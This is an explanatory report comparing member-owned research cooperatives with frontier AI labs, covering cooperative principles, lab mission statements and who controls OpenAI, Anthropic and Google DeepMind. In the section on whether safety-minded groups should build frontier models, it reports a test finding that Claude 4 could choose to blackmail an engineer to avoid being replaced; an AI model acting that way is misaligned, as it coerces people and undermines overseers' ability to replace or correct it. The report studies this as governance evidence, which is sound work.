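# Research cooperatives for beneficial AI: governance principles, aims and how they differ from frontier labs

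## What a research cooperative is and what it is being compared with

A research cooperative is a research organisation whose members control it by vote, usually with one vote each, however much money they have put in. The members may be the researchers who work there, the people who use its results, the institutions that fund it, or a mixture of these. *Building a better world*, from the United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), puts the number of cooperatives of all kinds at three million, with a billion members. Most of them trade in something, for example by selling farmers' crops or supplying households with groceries or electricity. Cooperatives that do research are unusual, and those that do research on artificial intelligence (AI) are even more so.

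Interest in research cooperatives comes from a worry about who controls AI. A few companies train the most capable models, and investors have a financial stake in each company. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that companies racing for profit and growth are unlikely to produce AI that serves human wellbeing, and suggest converting the core AI laboratories into nonprofits under collective ownership. How much this would change depends on what the new owners could decide and how much money they could take out, and cooperatives differ on both.

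### Votes, surplus and assets

It helps to ask of any organisation who votes, who receives the surplus (what remains of a year's income after costs), and who gets the assets if it closes. Hansmann's survey *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006) defines an owner as someone who has both the right to control a firm and the right to take its net earnings. Control means formal control, such as the power to elect directors or approve a merger, so a shareholder who never votes is still an owner. The question about assets is separate because a cooperative can share out its surplus every year and still forbid its members to divide its accumulated assets among themselves.

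An imaginary laboratory has 20 researchers and £10 million from five backers. One backer supplied £6 million and the other four supplied £1 million each. In a good year the laboratory earns £1 million more than it spends. Later it closes, with £5 million left after paying its debts.

| | Investor-owned firm | Nonprofit | Cooperative of the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes? | The backers, by shares held; the largest has 60% and can choose the board alone | Often only the directors, who choose their own successors | The 20 researchers, one vote each; the backers are lenders and have no vote |
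| Who receives the £1 million? | The backers, if the board pays it out: £600,000 to the largest, £100,000 to each of the others | Nobody; it stays in the laboratory | Whoever the members decide, for instance £400,000 to reserves and £600,000 to themselves by hours worked |
| Who gets the £5 million? | The backers: £3 million to the largest, £500,000 to each of the others | Another nonprofit or charity | Another cooperative or a charity, if the rules require it; otherwise perhaps the researchers, at £250,000 each |

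A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it to the people who control it, a rule called the non-distribution constraint. Hansmann concludes that a nonprofit has no owners, or that it owns itself. He calls the investor-owned firm a "capital cooperative" because it gives votes and earnings to the people who supply capital, in proportion to how much they supply. Many farm marketing cooperatives similarly allocate votes and earnings by the value of the crops each farmer delivers, so one member, one vote is the usual rule among cooperatives but not a universal one. On this view, a cooperative is much closer to a company than to a charity, because it has owners who may run it for their own benefit unless its rules provide otherwise.

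Only the bottom right-hand cell of the table is unsettled. The International Cooperative Alliance, the world federation of cooperatives, discourages members from sharing out a cooperative's assets when it closes, but does not forbid it (*Guidance Notes to the Co-operative Principles*). It objects partly because earlier members built up much of the wealth, so the split would be unfair, and partly because a large reserve gives current members a reason to wind the cooperative up or convert it into an investor-owned company (demutualisation). Some countries prevent this with an asset lock, a legal rule that the remaining assets must go to another cooperative or a charity. Elsewhere, a cooperative can write a similar rule into its bylaws. An asset lock matters much more for a laboratory that owns a valuable AI model than for a village shop, because selling the laboratory could earn each member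 a fortune.

### The seven principles, and where they fit research badly

The definition that most cooperatives recognise is in the International Cooperative Alliance's *Cooperative identity, values & principles*, which the federation adopted in 1995. A cooperative, on this definition, is an independent association of people who join voluntarily to meet common economic, social and cultural needs through an enterprise that they own jointly and control democratically. Many countries have written the statement, or parts of it, into their cooperative law, according to the International Cooperative Alliance's *Learn More about the Statement on the Cooperative Identity*. Seven principles go with it:

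1. **Voluntary and open membership.** Anyone who can use the cooperative's services and accepts the duties of membership may join, without discrimination.
2. **Democratic member control.** Members set policy and elect representatives who answer to them, and in an ordinary cooperative each member has one vote.
3. **Member economic participation.** Members contribute capital fairly, control it democratically, earn little or nothing on it, and decide how to use the surplus.
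4. **Autonomy and independence.** Any agreement with a government or an outside funder must leave the members in control.
5. **Education, training and information.** The cooperative trains its members and staff, and informs the public about cooperation.
6. **Cooperation among cooperatives.** Cooperatives work together through local, national and international bodies.
7. **Concern for community.** The cooperative works for the sustainable development of its community, through policies its members approve.

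Much of this applies easily to a laboratory, but the rule on surplus does not. Under the 1995 wording, members who share a surplus do so in proportion to their transactions with the cooperative. In a shop, a member who spent £1,000 on groceries receives twice the dividend of one who spent £500. A laboratory that publishes its findings for free has no purchases to count, and the people who gain most from its work may never have dealt with it. If the members are staff, the laboratory can count hours worked instead. If they are users, there is another difficulty, because the Alliance distinguishes surplus, which comes from business with members, from profit made on business with outsiders, which ought to go into a common reserve. On a strict reading, a user-owned laboratory that earned its income from outside clients would have almost nothing to share.

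Open membership is awkward too, because the test is whether a person can use the cooperative's services, and researchers work in a laboratory rather than use its services. The International Cooperative Alliance's *Discussion Draft 3* (2026), a proposed revision with a commentary, would open membership to people who can "contribute to or use" the services, and would let a cooperative restrict entry if the restriction were reasonable and related to its purpose. A laboratory would need the power to restrict entry, since it could hardly admit every applicant to sensitive work. The draft would also let members share surplus on "another equitable basis" and allow weighted votes where there are distinct classes of member. Weighted votes would suit a multi-stakeholder cooperative, in which staff, users and funders, for example, each hold a set share of the votes. None of this was in force in the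 summer of 2026. Wilson (2026), in *Invitation to Comment on Discussion Draft 3*, asked for comments by 31 July, and any change needs a congress of the Alliance followed by a majority vote in its general assembly.

The difficulty of raising capital is harder to fix with better drafting. The founders of the Rochdale society, the English shop of 1844 that became a model for much of the modern movement, saved for a year to put in £1 each, about a week and a half's wages for a skilled worker. The Alliance still ranks members first among the sources a cooperative should turn to for money and commercial lenders last, because outside investors may demand a say in key decisions in return. It suggests that difficulty raising capital may be why so few cooperatives do industrial production. No group of researchers could save enough from its wages to train a leading AI model. A cooperative that wanted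 to do so would need outside money from the start, and would have to negotiate for its autonomy when it had little to offer investors.

Of the listed principles, concern for community comes closest to a public purpose, but it gives the public no vote. The cooperative serves outsiders only through policies that its members approve. The 2026 draft would change "approved" to the weaker "supported". According to the commentary, this principle drew more criticism than any other during the consultation. Some critics feared that cooperatives were losing ground to socially conscious investor-owned firms.

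### What a research cooperative is not

People often use the word "cooperative" loosely for any group that works in a friendly and open way. One such group is the informal research collective, in which volunteers share code and ideas, usually online, without any legal membership. EleutherAI, known for training language models and releasing them openly, started in 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord, according to the online guide *What is everyone working on in AI alignment?*, and is now a nonprofit laboratory. Contributors to a collective may have considerable influence, but they have no legally enforceable vote, and the outcome of a dispute may depend on who controls the accounts and computers.

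A nonprofit laboratory has a legal form and may have the same stated purpose as a research cooperative, but it is usually run by an appointed board that the staff cannot remove. The two forms can overlap. *Structure EA organizations as WSDNs*, a post on the forum of the effective altruism movement (whose followers try to work out how to do the most good), recommends the "worker self-directed nonprofit". The author reasons that because nobody can own a nonprofit, a cooperative nonprofit is one whose staff manage themselves, but found no research on how well this works. Such a nonprofit is a research cooperative in the sense used here if its bylaws let the staff elect and dismiss the board, but not if its managers simply choose to consult everyone, because they can stop doing so.

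"Cooperative AI" is a different subject, the study of how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. *Cooperative AI*, a research summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of self-driving cars, which are getting good at handling the physical world but are still poor at coordinating with other cars and with pedestrians. Companies and universities can do this research regardless of who owns them. The cooperative movement has also begun to use the term for AI that cooperatives build or use, and a 2025 conference in Istanbul took it as its title.

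### A missing example

No organisation legally owned by its members appears to be devoted to advanced AI research or to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *The Other AI*, an essay for the Canadian technology cooperative Hypha, Andi (2026) reports a conversation at the Istanbul conference with Melissa Torres, a member of the cooperative behind the handwriting-recognition service Transkribus. Torres knew of no other AI project under cooperative governance. Andi knew of other cooperatives interested in AI, but thought Transkribus was the only one that had developed its own model. In a survey for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Trebor Scholz and Mark Esposito describe cooperatives that host data, manage health records or organise the workers who label training data, but none that does alignment research or trains frontier models.

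Some organisations resemble a research cooperative in some respects. According to Co-op News, the CosyAI coalition plans a set of cooperatively owned AI tools built to common safety standards, but it focuses more on products than research. The AI Alliance's work includes safety research, but it pursues this through two nonprofit organisations, one of them an industry association.

The people best placed to know of a member-owned alignment laboratory do not mention one, although a small or recent one could easily have escaped notice and nobody seems to have made a systematic census. Torres attributed the apparent absence mainly to a lack of start-up funding, and the report *Cooperative AI?* likewise argues that the sector's enormous demand for resources effectively shuts cooperatives out. Nobody can observe how such a laboratory behaves under pressure, so the evidence has to come from cooperatives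 in other trades, nonprofit laboratories and the companies themselves, none of which is quite the same.

### The frontier labs and "beneficial AI"

This report compares research cooperatives with frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015 and now operates as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models and is also a public benefit corporation, with a separate trust that can appoint a majority of its directors. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, is part of Google, which is owned by Alphabet. None of these labs is a cooperative. Any employees who own shares vote as shareholders, by the number of shares they hold.

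"Beneficial AI" usually means AI that does no grave harm and whose benefits reach society as a whole. Hardly anyone opposes that, but people disagree about what it requires. O'Neill and colleagues take benefit to mean that everyone's needs are met within the planet's environmental limits. They would cap the energy and computing power that AI may use, and would favour tools that people direct over "agentic" systems that act on their own. They contrast this with effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement whose supporters hold that fast, unconstrained technological development is the way to solve global problems. Both camps believe they are describing what is good for humanity, so adopting "beneficial AI" as its purpose may not help a laboratory decide whether to build a more powerful model next year.

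Research cooperatives and frontier labs also differ in whose benefit counts. One Project's *How to Make AI*, which proposes a global assembly to govern the technology, accepts that alignment research is worthwhile but points out that even a perfectly aligned system would be aligned to somebody's objectives, and that at present these tend to be the objectives of whoever pays. A cooperative puts its members in the place of the paying customer or investor. This suits a farmers' cooperative, which exists to serve its farmers, but it suits AI much less well. O'Neill and colleagues, who are sympathetic to worker cooperatives, observe that all of humanity has a stake in AI, not only the employees of particular companies. They see this as a strong argument for public ownership, or for an international research institution like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. A cooperative for beneficial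 AI would need some reason, written into its rules, to act for people other than its members.

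## What the organisations say they are for: founding documents compared

All three frontier labs have written purposes that reach beyond their owners. Google DeepMind's mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which legally created the company, gives its public benefit as "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Lévesque (2026) compares the companies' statements in *Public Good or Private Gain?* and finds their aspirations "remarkably similar".

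A cooperative could adopt any of these sentences unchanged. Cohen and Suzor argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (2024) that, because people disagree about what benefit requires, who decides, how they settle disagreements and how they account for the result matter more than the stated aim. A mission text is more informative when it commits the organisation to doing something or giving something up.

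The table compares two frontier labs and two nonprofit laboratories on five questions. The nonprofits, neither of which is a cooperative, are LawZero and Resolution. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched LawZero in 2025. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the research group Timaeus founded Resolution in 2026, originally as Sequent.

| | OpenAI (2018 Charter) | Anthropic (benefit clause) | LawZero (launch statement) | Resolution (founding plans) |
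|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is to benefit? | All of humanity | Humanity, over the long term | Humanity | No named group; the aim is well-founded confidence that very powerful AI will be safe |
| Will it build the most capable systems? | Yes | It will build "advanced AI" | Not a stated aim; it plans an AI that does not act on its own | No; it plans to use other laboratories' models |
| What about revenue? | No target, but it expects to need "substantial resources" | Not mentioned | Safety comes before commercial imperatives | It seeks $100–150 million from funders to begin with |
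| What will it publish? | Most research in 2018, less later, but more on safety | Not mentioned | No promise | Most work, quickly, after a check for possible misuse |
| What would make it stop? | A careful rival close to building AGI | Not mentioned | No condition | No condition |

Google DeepMind's single sentence states that the company will build AI and that humanity will benefit, which covers only the first two questions. Omissions matter more in some of these texts than in others because they are different kinds of document. Anthropic's clause is one sentence in a legal document, where nobody would expect a publication policy, while OpenAI's Charter is a statement of strategy with room for all five subjects.

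Some alternatives put openness at the centre of their purpose. Trillium Labs is a nonprofit "working to build the open science of frontier AI", according to Interconnects, a newsletter founded by Trillium's executive director, Nathan Lambert. It concentrates on post-training, the stage that turns a model that only predicts text into one that is useful for particular tasks. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers that trained the language model BLOOM in 2022, had an ethical charter whose values included openness, reproducibility and diversity. Its members committed to releasing their results openly while taking account of the risks of misuse. These groups would consider a safe model a failure if outsiders could not study it, whereas LawZero and Resolution could consider the same model a success.

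### The Asilomar principles

Many phrases in these documents have a common forerunner in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, invited researchers and business people to a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar in California. It surveyed them beforehand and turned the answers into a draft list. According to New Atlas' *Move over Asimov*, a principle stayed on the list only if 90% of the scientists agreed with it.

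The first of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles is that researchers should aim for "beneficial intelligence" rather than intelligence without a direction. The last is that superintelligence should be developed for the benefit of all humanity "rather than one state or organization". The principle on racing is that teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", but it includes no guidance for a team whose rivals refuse to cooperate.

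The principles have 5,720 signatures but are not binding. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, call many of them vague and inconsistent. They point out that an undirected system might still be beneficial and that a controlled one might be harmful. They also object that an invitation-only meeting let the technology's developers set the terms on which everyone else would discuss it.

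Blue and Hogan's comparison with an earlier conference at Asilomar is more useful to anyone designing an institution. In 1975 molecular biologists met there to decide how experiments that combined DNA from different organisms could resume after a voluntary moratorium. They recommended physical and biological barriers to contain the new organisms, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health put these into its funding guidelines. Biologists who wanted grants then had a reason to comply, whereas the AI principles relied on the goodwill of those who signed. Blue and Hogan do not regard the 1975 meeting as a model of democracy either, because it too left the public out.

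The AI principles remained in use mainly as a text to quote. A resolution introduced in California's legislature in 2023 reprinted them (LegiScan). That year the Future of Life Institute cited them in an open letter, complaining that nobody was planning for advanced AI with the care they called for. It asked all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. By 2025 the institute was calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that it would be safe and strong public support for building it, in a statement that has more than 106,000 signatures. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced a new set of principles, which the institute issued in March 2026 with conservative, progressive and civil-society groups. Over nine years, the institute had moved from seeking agreement among developers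 to organising public pressure on them.

### What OpenAI promised and later left out

OpenAI went further than Asilomar in its 2018 Charter by promising to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety precautions. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

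This promise is unusually specific, with a trigger, an action and a kind of organisation that would benefit. It is also easy to escape, because OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was. The promise would not apply while OpenAI was in the lead, or if the leading rival were reckless, which is when a race would be most dangerous. Still, it is the only explicit stopping condition in the documents in the table, and it came from a frontier lab rather than one of the nonprofits that criticise such labs.

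In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles that omits the Charter's pledge to step aside. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeats the mission and adds that OpenAI expects periods in which it will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This covers more situations than the old pledge, since it could apply when OpenAI is ahead. But it is a forecast, with no trigger and no action that an outsider could check. Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of OpenAI's willingness to step aside. However, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so OpenAI has not clearly withdrawn the pledge. Altman promises to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but does not explain the omission.

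OpenAI's tax filings show a longer series of changes. Every year a US nonprofit must describe its mission to the tax authority, which can use the description to judge whether the organisation still deserves its exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, collected the wording from 2016 to 2024:

| Filing | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI aims to benefit "humanity as a whole", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It wants to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans openly. |
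| 2018 | The sentence about sharing plans and working as part of a larger community disappears. |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity". |
| 2021 | OpenAI will develop and deploy safe AI itself, where before it would help the world to do so. |
| 2022 | The mission is now to build AI that "safely" benefits humanity. |
| 2024 | One sentence replaces the whole text: OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. |

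Press coverage concentrated on the word "safely". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, linked the word's removal to OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company. The word had been there only since 2022, although every earlier version had mentioned safe AI in some form. OpenAI had used almost the same words as the new sentence in its Charter six years before, so its stated aim had hardly changed. But over the years it had removed the surrounding detail about openness, money and safety, which someone could have used to hold it to account.

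The line about financial return described OpenAI's finances poorly even before the company dropped it. It was still in the filing for 2023, the year OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described a cap on what its shareholders could earn. The company said the cap was meant to avoid an incentive to make unlimited money by releasing something catastrophically dangerous. An organisation with shareholders has some need to generate a return, even if it limits what they can earn. OpenAI has since dropped the capped-profit structure too.

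### Building AI as part of the purpose

Anthropic changed its wording too, but less. Willison (2026) found that its 2021 certificate committed it to developing advanced AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions replaced this with the long-term benefit of humanity. The verbs stayed the same. Anthropic's stated benefit is to "develop and maintain" advanced AI, so building it is part of the purpose, not only a means. The word "responsibly" leaves room for delay, but giving up development altogether would be hard to reconcile with the clause. Elsewhere Anthropic has described its mission as making sure that the world gets through the transition to transformative AI safely, which an organisation could pursue without training any models.

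Revenue is also part of Anthropic's strategy, although the clause does not mention it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that the founders believe Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technical development and commercialisation. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 but still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion, according to a securities filing that Lévesque cites. She doubts that any of the companies has the right incentives to put humanity first under such financial pressure, and concludes that all of them settle conflicts in favour of financial interest.

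LawZero has a narrower technical aim. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without having goals of its own. Given some statements about the world, it would estimate the probability that another statement is true, and it would keep no memory between questions. Developers could use it as a guardrail around an ordinary AI agent. Before the agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate how likely the action was to cause harm, and the system would block the action if the risk was too high. This may not work, but the aim is specific enough that failure would be clear, unlike the aim of benefiting humanity.

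Resolution's founders want reasons for confidence in an AI system before anyone trains it. They think the frontier labs mostly find faults in existing models and correct them, without learning when the corrections will stop working. They plan to combine mathematical theory with experiments and use AI to automate much of the research. Neither LawZero nor Resolution said at its launch what finding would make it abandon its programme. LawZero may later need such a rule, because Bengio hopes eventually to design safe agents as well as guardrails for unsafe ones.

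### Whether a safety-minded organisation should train frontier models

These organisations disagree most over whether a body that worries about advanced AI should build it. OpenAI argued in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge to affect what AGI does to society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Another argument is that safety research needs the most capable models, since some dangerous behaviour may appear only in them. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

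Bengio's launch statement for LawZero gives this some support. He cites a report that Claude 4 could choose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced as one of his reasons for founding the organisation. The report came from the model's system card, in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model, so Bengio was relying on evidence from one of the companies in the race he criticises.

The case against starting a new laboratory is that it adds to the competition, whatever its founders intended. Bengio compares AI development to driving up an unfamiliar mountain road in thick fog, without guardrails, while competition between companies and countries encourages everyone to accelerate. A careful laboratory may still have to release impressive products to pay for its research, and its rivals will respond to those products even if they don't read the research.

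Those in favour of building reply that abstaining slows nobody else down and leaves the frontier to less careful people. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes the companies as seeing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would gain from joint restraint but loses by holding back alone. The weakness of this reply is that every laboratory can use it, including one that is wrong about how careful it is. If they all use it, they end up in the race they say they want to avoid.

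Events in 2026 gave both sides evidence. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories accepted that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone. According to Fortune (2026), they did not yet ask any company to slow down. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a deliberate slowdown, and within a day leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed. An academic making the same appeal would probably not have had that response, so being at the frontier does seem to bring influence, but it had not brought enough for any of the companies to slow down by itself. Martin adds that Anthropic and OpenAI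 were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and that the markets' reaction was a strong incentive to keep going.

Resolution uses other organisations' frontier models instead of building its own. Its founders considered joining an existing laboratory, which would have made access easier. They preferred independence because they may need to warn the public that alignment is harder than the companies hope, and because they think safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few ideas. Resolution therefore depends on companies to share their models. Its founders expect that the best models will sometimes stay unreleased for long periods, and that companies may refuse to share them with anyone who lacks expensive security. Trillium has a similar difficulty. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, warns that complete post-training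 at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it needs, though he thinks enough funding and commitment could solve this.

Whether a laboratory needs a frontier model therefore depends largely on what it wants to study. A mathematician trying to prove that a training method is safe needs one less than someone looking for deception in the newest systems, and plenty of work falls between the two. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, Lambert (2026) says published research has neglected questions such as how developers create a model's personality and how that affects safety and trust. It is harder to judge how much a new entrant speeds up the race, because nobody can observe what the others would have done without it. A small cooperative that trained a model well behind the frontier would probably add little to the race, but it would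 also gain little influence or research access, which are the main reasons for building a model. It would need a different reason, such as BigScience's wish to let outsiders see how a large model is made.

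## Who holds power at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind: filings and agreements

The frontier labs describe their missions in similar terms but differ in who could act if a lab ignored its mission. That depends on who appoints and removes the directors, who can stop a model's release, who can change these arrangements, and who can go to court. Some of the most important documents became public only on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed for an initial public offering (IPO). Four days earlier, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, had reported that the terms of Anthropic's trust were still secret.

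### The duties of a public benefit corporation

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), directors of such a company must balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation.

The law does not specify how much weight each of these should get. For example, directors could lawfully release a model now or test it for three more months, even if the delay would lose $2 billion in sales. Very few decisions would breach the duty, because Delaware's statute treats it as satisfied if the directors are informed, have no personal interest in the outcome, and do not choose something that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve.

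The public benefit corporation form therefore does more to protect directors who put the mission first than to compel them to do so. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered far more than the company seemed to be worth, so in Gadinis's view the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

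Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance, and only if they own enough shares. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together hold at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they must hold either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's offer price was $83. At that price, $2 million would buy about 24,100 shares, which an investment fund could easily afford. OpenAI was still private when Anthropic listed, and 2% of its shares would have cost $10 billion at its October 2025 valuation. Going public therefore makes it much easier for shareholders to bring such a case, but doesn't improve their chances of winning.

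Anthropic's benefit clause names humanity, but a member of the public who thinks the company has neglected humanity cannot sue under it. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Someone harmed by a model might have a claim under other laws, but the case would be about the harm, not about how the directors weighed the mission.

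A public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its stated benefit, but the law lets its board choose the objectives and standards. The company can also commit itself to an outside standard. The experts Ortutay interviewed thought that Anthropic's filing left it wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it was benefiting society. Anthropic has put about 5% of its stock into a fund for public benefit. The size of the fund can be measured, but it does not show whether the company is developing AI responsibly.

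### Anthropic

Anthropic has seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects four of them through a special share. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. The company's seven co-founders control that vote through another special share, which always carries 50.1% of the votes however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their share, its votes split the same way as the public's shares.

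The trust's majority of four seats out of seven is not fully secure. Ortutay reports that the trust elects three directors outright, but the fourth needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. If the committee refuses, it can send the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The same procedure applies if the trust tries to remove this director without alleging misconduct. In a serious dispute, the trust and the founders could each count on three directors, and the seventh would depend on the employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

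Anthropic's employee vote is the closest thing to a members' vote at any of the three labs, though in a research cooperative the staff would elect the whole board. Anthropic gives staff other than the co-founders a class of shares that have no financial value and let them vote on only a few matters. The staff do not nominate anyone for the disputed seat, and they vote on it only if the committee refers it to them.

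Outside investors in Anthropic have much less power than their money would normally buy. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that before the IPO, investors with voting preferred shares elected one director. The founders now control that seat and two others. Zinner reports that after the IPO, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, both in shares that do not vote on general matters. Google, which has a competing AI laboratory, therefore shares in Anthropic's profits but does not help choose its directors.

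Investors can also gain influence through contracts. Several of Anthropic's shareholders supply it with chips or computing capacity, under agreements that govern when it can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner cautions that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. But about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year after September 2026, so a long pause in releases would be expensive no matter who ordered it.

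#### Who chooses and checks the trustees

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating committee. They serve one-year terms, which can be renewed indefinitely. In November 2026 the trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former central banker; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. The fifth seat was vacant. Mowshowitz considers them a good governance body but not an AI safety body. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the law scholar Kevin Frazier, who calls the design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and notes that the founders helped select the first trustees.

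An outside shareholder who thinks the trustees are ignoring their duties faces a much higher barrier than one who sues over the duty to balance. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), a shareholder or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the case. That stake would cost tens of billions of dollars at the offer price. Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares would apparently not count. The company, the trustees and the founders' holding company can also enforce the trust agreement, but an outsider would be most likely to question the conduct of these same parties.

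#### Who can stop a release

The trust has no general power to stop a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plan can go ahead.

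Sharma reports one important exception, which applies when Anthropic wants to proceed largely because its model adds little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. Both the board and the trust must then explicitly approve the risk report. A second opinion is sensible here because every company in a race can point to its rivals to justify proceeding. The trust must also receive advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which loops thinks is meant to give its directors time to object.

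In other cases, the trust would have to work through the directors it elects, and replace them if they disagreed with it. That could take longer than a release decision allows. Sharma suggests that boards decide in advance who can impose a pause, what evidence would trigger it and who could override it, and that they ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay. Without a budget for the delay, stopping a release might cause a financial crisis.

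#### Who can change the arrangement

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a rule that once let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The new arrangement is harder to change. Stokel-Walker describes any change as needing substantial agreement from several parties, and the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so outside investors cannot outvote them. This protects the trust from impatient shareholders, but it would also make a badly designed trust hard to fix.

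The balance will shift as the founders leave, because their special share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the founders' share lapses. For now, the trust is better understood as a check on the founders than as the company's controller.

### OpenAI

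A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of OpenAI and can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. The power over directors is a separate right, since a 26% shareholder would not normally control a board. OpenAI confirmed this right in October 2025 in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, who supervises charitable assets in the state. The company was turning its business into a public benefit corporation and wanted the attorney general not to object.

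According to Stokel-Walker, the memorandum also gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee authority to require changes to safety procedures and to halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. On questions of safety and security, the terms of the restructuring require the company's directors to consider only the mission, whereas they must ordinarily balance it against shareholders' returns.

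Most release decisions start with an internal Safety Advisory Group, which assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can intervene if it disagrees. On paper, the committee has the strongest power to stop a release at any of the three labs, because it does not need to replace a director or the chief executive first.

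Its main weakness is that many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation wanted to dismiss the company's directors for neglecting the mission, its directors would largely be dismissing themselves. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have reduced the nonprofit mostly to giving grants. But she says of directors with both roles that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

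OpenAI has partly separated the Foundation's board from the company's. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined in September 2026, sit only on the Foundation's board. Christiano also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The two directors give the Foundation some independent judgment, but they are not a majority of its board. The public, for whose benefit the Foundation exists, does not elect any of its directors.

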